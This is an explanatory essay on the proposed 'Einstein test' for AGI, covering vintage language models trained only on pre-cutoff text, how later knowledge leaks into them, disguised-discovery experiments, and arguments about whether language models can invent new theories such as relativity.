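A less drastic way to stop a system from copying known answers is to train it only on human text written before a certain date. If it then reaches a result that people found later, it can't have read that result. According to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026, Hassabis was proposing an "Einstein test" of this kind for AGI, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

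Accounts of the test differ. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the model learns only what people knew by 1901 and has to reach the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. This problem differs from the 1911 version because, by around 1901, experiments had already challenged the old physics by failing to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Newton's theory of gravity faced no comparable problem in 1911.

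### The Einstein Test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld turned the idea into a five-step protocol, which they also called the Einstein Test.

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and collects everything known before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but gets no other outside knowledge.
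3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time couldn't solve, without pointing to the facts that later turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the result if the data existed then or if the equipment of the period could have produced it. Otherwise the team replies that the experiment isn't feasible. The system can then design another, and the experts must see that someone carries it out.
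5. The test ends when the system presents an answer or gives up. Experts check the answer formally and compare it with the historical breakthrough. A theory that is equivalent or better passes.

The choice in the second step is hidden because a developer who knew that the test would involve general relativity could build curved geometry into the network. In the fourth step, the system has to work out which measurement would help, so the protocol tests more than reading.

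The third step is very hard to get right. In the protocol's own example, special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. But Einstein derived time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, from the new theory, and hardly any physicist in 1904 would have listed it as an open problem. Asking for an explanation of time dilation reveals that time can run at different rates, which is most of the insight.

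Benrimoh and colleagues leave several matters open, including time limits, the choice of experts, and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also propose a forward-looking version, in which the system gets all current knowledge and must make a new breakthrough in a given field. Future knowledge can't leak into that version, but the testers have no known answer to check the result against, so a verdict could take years. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight it predicts in 1919.

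One compromise is to test AI systems on unpublished work. Benrimoh and colleagues mention a system that received only introductory information about a problem in microbiology and proposed a hypothesis that matched the researchers' unpublished findings. Testers can run this kind of trial on the strongest current models. However, researchers' earlier papers often contain clues to what they are about to publish, which weakens the test.

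### The first vintage models

A vintage language model is one trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. Michael Hla built one, GPT-1900, to try Hassabis's question. It has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described the experiments that had puzzled physicists and asked the model what followed from them. Some of its answers resembled later ideas, for example that light comes in definite quantities of energy. Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason properly and showed only glimpses of the right intuition. The prompts also helped the model by presenting the puzzles already framed.

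Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, is larger, with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, though the two were similar in basic language comprehension and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap on knowledge questions.

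One test used the programming language Python, which first appeared in 1991. Talkie and smaller vintage models were given a few example programs in the prompt and had to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than the modern models but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

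Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but such a short function allows only a few sensible changes, so one of 100 attempts could easily succeed by luck. The result is still a real, if tiny, case of learning outside the training distribution, since Python did not exist in 1930.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. Its 54 billion tokens date from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of them come from digitised books in Harvard's library. The model went through this text about two and a half times. Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models on multiple-choice questions about school science, where guessing scores about 25%. (This test shares the name ARC with the puzzles described earlier but has nothing to do with them.)

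| Model | Text up to | Weights | Training text, in tokens | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume later knowledge, so the scores understate what the older models can do. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model at that level was unlikely to derive relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether language models can make discoveries.

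### How later knowledge gets in

Collections of old text often contain newer text. A library may date a 1960s reprint by its first edition, or a scanned novel may open with an editor's recent introduction. TimeCapsuleLLM, another vintage model, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, yet it produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie's makers filtered out documents with suspicious combinations of words, but the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. It also has a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

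Luo and colleagues look for leaks with a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measure how surprising a model finds the description of each event, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability of the description) / (length in bytes)

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, so a 100-byte description has a surprise of 1 if the model gives it a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, and 1.1 if the probability is 2<sup>−110</sup>, about a thousand times smaller. Surprise is higher for events after a vintage model's cutoff date, while for a modern model, Llama 3.1, it stays fairly level across the centuries. Luo and colleagues also ask the models directly what happened and when, since a correct answer about a later event reveals a leak of later knowledge.

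These checks are good at detecting leaked general knowledge of a later era but much weaker at detecting a single leaked idea. A 2,000-token preface explaining relativity would make up about one part in 11 million of GPT-1900's training text. It would hardly change the model's average surprise at 20th-century events, but it could invalidate a test of whether the model can rediscover relativity. Anyone who claims a rediscovery will have to search the training text for that specific discovery, including paraphrases of it.

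Poor scans also make training less efficient. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software built on language models makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages, which is worse than a misspelt word when the aim is to withhold later knowledge.

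Modern knowledge can also enter after pretraining. A vintage base model still has to learn to answer questions, and the usual question-and-answer datasets are modern. Levine and colleagues made their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this process.

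A judge with knowledge of the later science is a more serious risk, because every verdict carries some information about the answer. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can pick out one idea from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. GPT-1900 was also trained with a modern model as its judge. If such a judge rewards physical reasoning it rates as promising, it can lead a model towards relativity without mentioning it.

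TypewriterLM has the strictest protection so far against later knowledge. The answers in its training examples may contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself and produced most of a further 287,860 examples. The word restriction keeps almost all modern vocabulary out of the answers, but a modern model still influenced which questions were asked.

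### Too little old text

Vintage models are weak mainly because their makers have so little text. The open model Instella-MoE was trained on about 27 times as many tokens as talkie and 320 times as many as GPT-1900. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In April they were training a model comparable to GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. In October, *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (Wilkowski, 2026) still described the shortage of ready-to-use historical text as an obstacle to very large models.

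A later cutoff would provide more text. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which researchers built to test financial forecasts without hindsight. A model trained on text up to 2000 can learn from the early web, but fewer great discoveries have been made since then for it to find.

The shortage of training text is a problem only for machines that learn as current models do. GPT-1900's training text is about 165 times as long as everything a child hears by the age of 13, and Einstein made his discoveries after taking in far less language than the model did. People who define intelligence as efficient learning could therefore count a vintage model's failure as evidence against its intelligence, rather than excusing the failure for lack of training text.

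### Disguising a discovery

Researchers can avoid the shortage by using a modern model and hiding which discovery they are asking about. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution instead of recognising the name.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind on reinterpretation, a kind of discovery in which scientists keep the equations but change what they mean. Special relativity contains a good example:

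t′ = (t − vx/c<sup>2</sup>) / √(1 − v<sup>2</sup>/c<sup>2</sup>)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for a second observer moving at speed v, and c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré had treated t′ as a fictitious time that made the calculation work, but Einstein took it to be the time the second observer's clock shows. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock advances eight seconds while ten pass for the observer at rest.

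The experiment gave a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI two explanations, and the model had to pick the one that was a reinterpretation. The experiment used three historical episodes and two invented ones, with twelve trials each. Each episode appeared first with its real names, then with every name replaced, and finally with the names replaced and the statistics removed.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
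|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%. The model could still recognise relativity in disguise because the expression (1 − v<sup>2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognisable whichever letters are used. Without that episode, the disguised scores fall to 35% and 42%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

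That explanation fits the quasicrystals, but it is harder to reconcile with the invented episodes. The model got 83% of those right when the names were left in, though no history book describes them. Meaningful names may make a problem easier to follow. A physicist comparing two theories in which "mass" and "time" had been renamed "A7" and "K2" would also make more mistakes. The experiment needs a further condition, in which an unfamiliar episode has its own meaningful vocabulary, and a comparison with human experts on the same material. It also tested only one fairly small model on five episodes, so stronger models might do better.

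A more basic limit of disguise is that, in this experiment, somebody had already thought of the right explanation and the model only had to recognise it.

### Whether a language model can make the jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't invent a theory like general relativity, even if they can recognise one. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Suppose a blown fuse always puts out the lamps in a house. Deduction is inferring from this rule and a blown fuse that the lamps are out. Induction is inferring the rule after seeing many blown fuses put the lamps out. Abduction is seeing that the lamps are out and suggesting that a fuse may have blown.

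Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and can perform ordinary abduction, which The Decoder compares to a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. He thinks they lack the ability to invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

General relativity is his example because the data did not call for it. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass, m<sub>i</sub>, determines how strongly it resists a push, and its gravitational mass, m<sub>g</sub>, determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Near the ground, it therefore falls with acceleration

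a = (m<sub>g</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>) · g

All bodies fall equally fast because their inertial and gravitational masses are equal, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion by Einstein's time. In Newton's theory, this equality was a coincidence, yet the theory's predictions were nearly all correct. The one known exception was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. A machine that adjusts its theory to reduce errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Adding a planet would also have been a much simpler way to explain Mercury's drift than replacing Newton's account of space and time.

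Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates towards them all equally, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, so inertial and gravitational mass must be equal. Zahavy thinks Einstein found this equivalence principle by drawing on the bodily experience of weight and motion, which a model trained on text doesn't have. He proposes giving models a simulated world in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens to the people inside.

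His argument implies that Hassabis's version of the test would give the model much of the jump in advance. Einstein had the idea and published it in 1907, so a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include it. The remaining work was mostly finding the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly do if it started from Einstein's assumptions. A test of the jump itself would need text that stops before the end of 1907. An English-only collection might miss Einstein's German paper, but it would also miss much of the other physics he relied on.

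The conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is stronger than the evidence for it. Zahavy ran no experiment, and Einstein's recollections of thinking without words show how one person made the jump, which doesn't rule out other ways. The point about errors applies to a system that only fits observations, but a model can also look for contradictions between theories. Zahavy agrees that it might notice the clash between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time.

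Physicists have also found new concepts by requiring a theory to be consistent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists several from particle physics. For example, physicists introduced the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out in the equations, and experiments found it later. The idea did not come from a sensation of falling or pushing. Because a proof checker can partly verify the mathematics involved, this route may suit current models better than Einstein's.

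### Answers without theories

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), physicists who work on AI for physics, raise a related worry in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* They argue that AI has been moving away from theories. Human physics went roughly from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to fitting equations to data, as Kepler did, to building theories on principles. Early discovery programs searched for explicit equations, but the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing a law that anyone can read.

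They divide discoveries into three rough categories.

| Category | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A new solution or capability | the transistor | protein and weather prediction |
| A new equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | a formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A new mathematical framework or principle | calculus, field theory | none |

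The empty cell in the last row dates from July 2026. The mathematical proofs of that autumn were much harder than anything in the AI column, but they answered questions that people had already posed. Shalyt and colleagues think the missing skill is posing the right question.

They accept that the trend reflects what people have chosen to build, because accurate predictions are immediately useful, rather than a law about AI. They also suggest that a machine might find a new framework it can't explain to people. The last step of the Einstein Test, a formal comparison with the human theory, would then be hard to carry out even if the machine had succeeded.

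A test that gives the system a puzzle doesn't measure the missing skill, which is finding the problem in the first place. To measure it, testers would have to give a vintage model all of physics up to 1907, ask only what most needs explaining, and see whether it picks the equality of inertial and gravitational mass from hundreds of real and imaginary problems.

### Reading a pass or a failure

A failure means little unless the model is strong enough to understand the theory it was meant to discover. Testers can check this by giving a copy of the model Einstein's assumptions and asking for the consequences. If the original fails but the copy can derive time dilation, the difficulty is in finding the assumptions, not in reasoning from them. If both fail, as a model at GPT-1900's level surely would, the testers have learned only that the model is weak.

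If a model passed the test with no later knowledge in its training data, that would be strong evidence that it can go beyond what people knew in physics, a field where the 2026 proofs offer little guidance. The result would not satisfy someone who objects to any use of human knowledge, since the model would still have been trained on human work from before the cutoff.

The test is far too strict as a requirement for AGI. Einstein was the only physicist working in 1911 who found general relativity, though the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind by 1915. Hassabis wants a machine with the full range of human abilities, which includes Einstein's, but no single person has that range. Einstein also relied on other people's work. Ernst Mach had questioned Newton's idea of absolute motion, James Clerk Maxwell had shown what a field theory looks like, and Marcel Grossmann supplied the geometry.

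The protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues stops a system when it gives an incorrect answer and asserts that it is correct. Einstein would have failed this test. In 1913 he and Grossmann had very nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption and published a wrong theory, which Einstein needed two more years to correct.

Testers could lower the standard by starting with discoveries that several people made independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. Such results were evidently within reach of a very good scientist at the time. Talkie's makers list Turing's paper, the helicopter and the photocopying process among the later ideas they would like to try on a model whose training data stops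 in 1930. If a model could reach the results that two or three people found, but not those that only one person found, its failures would then be informative.
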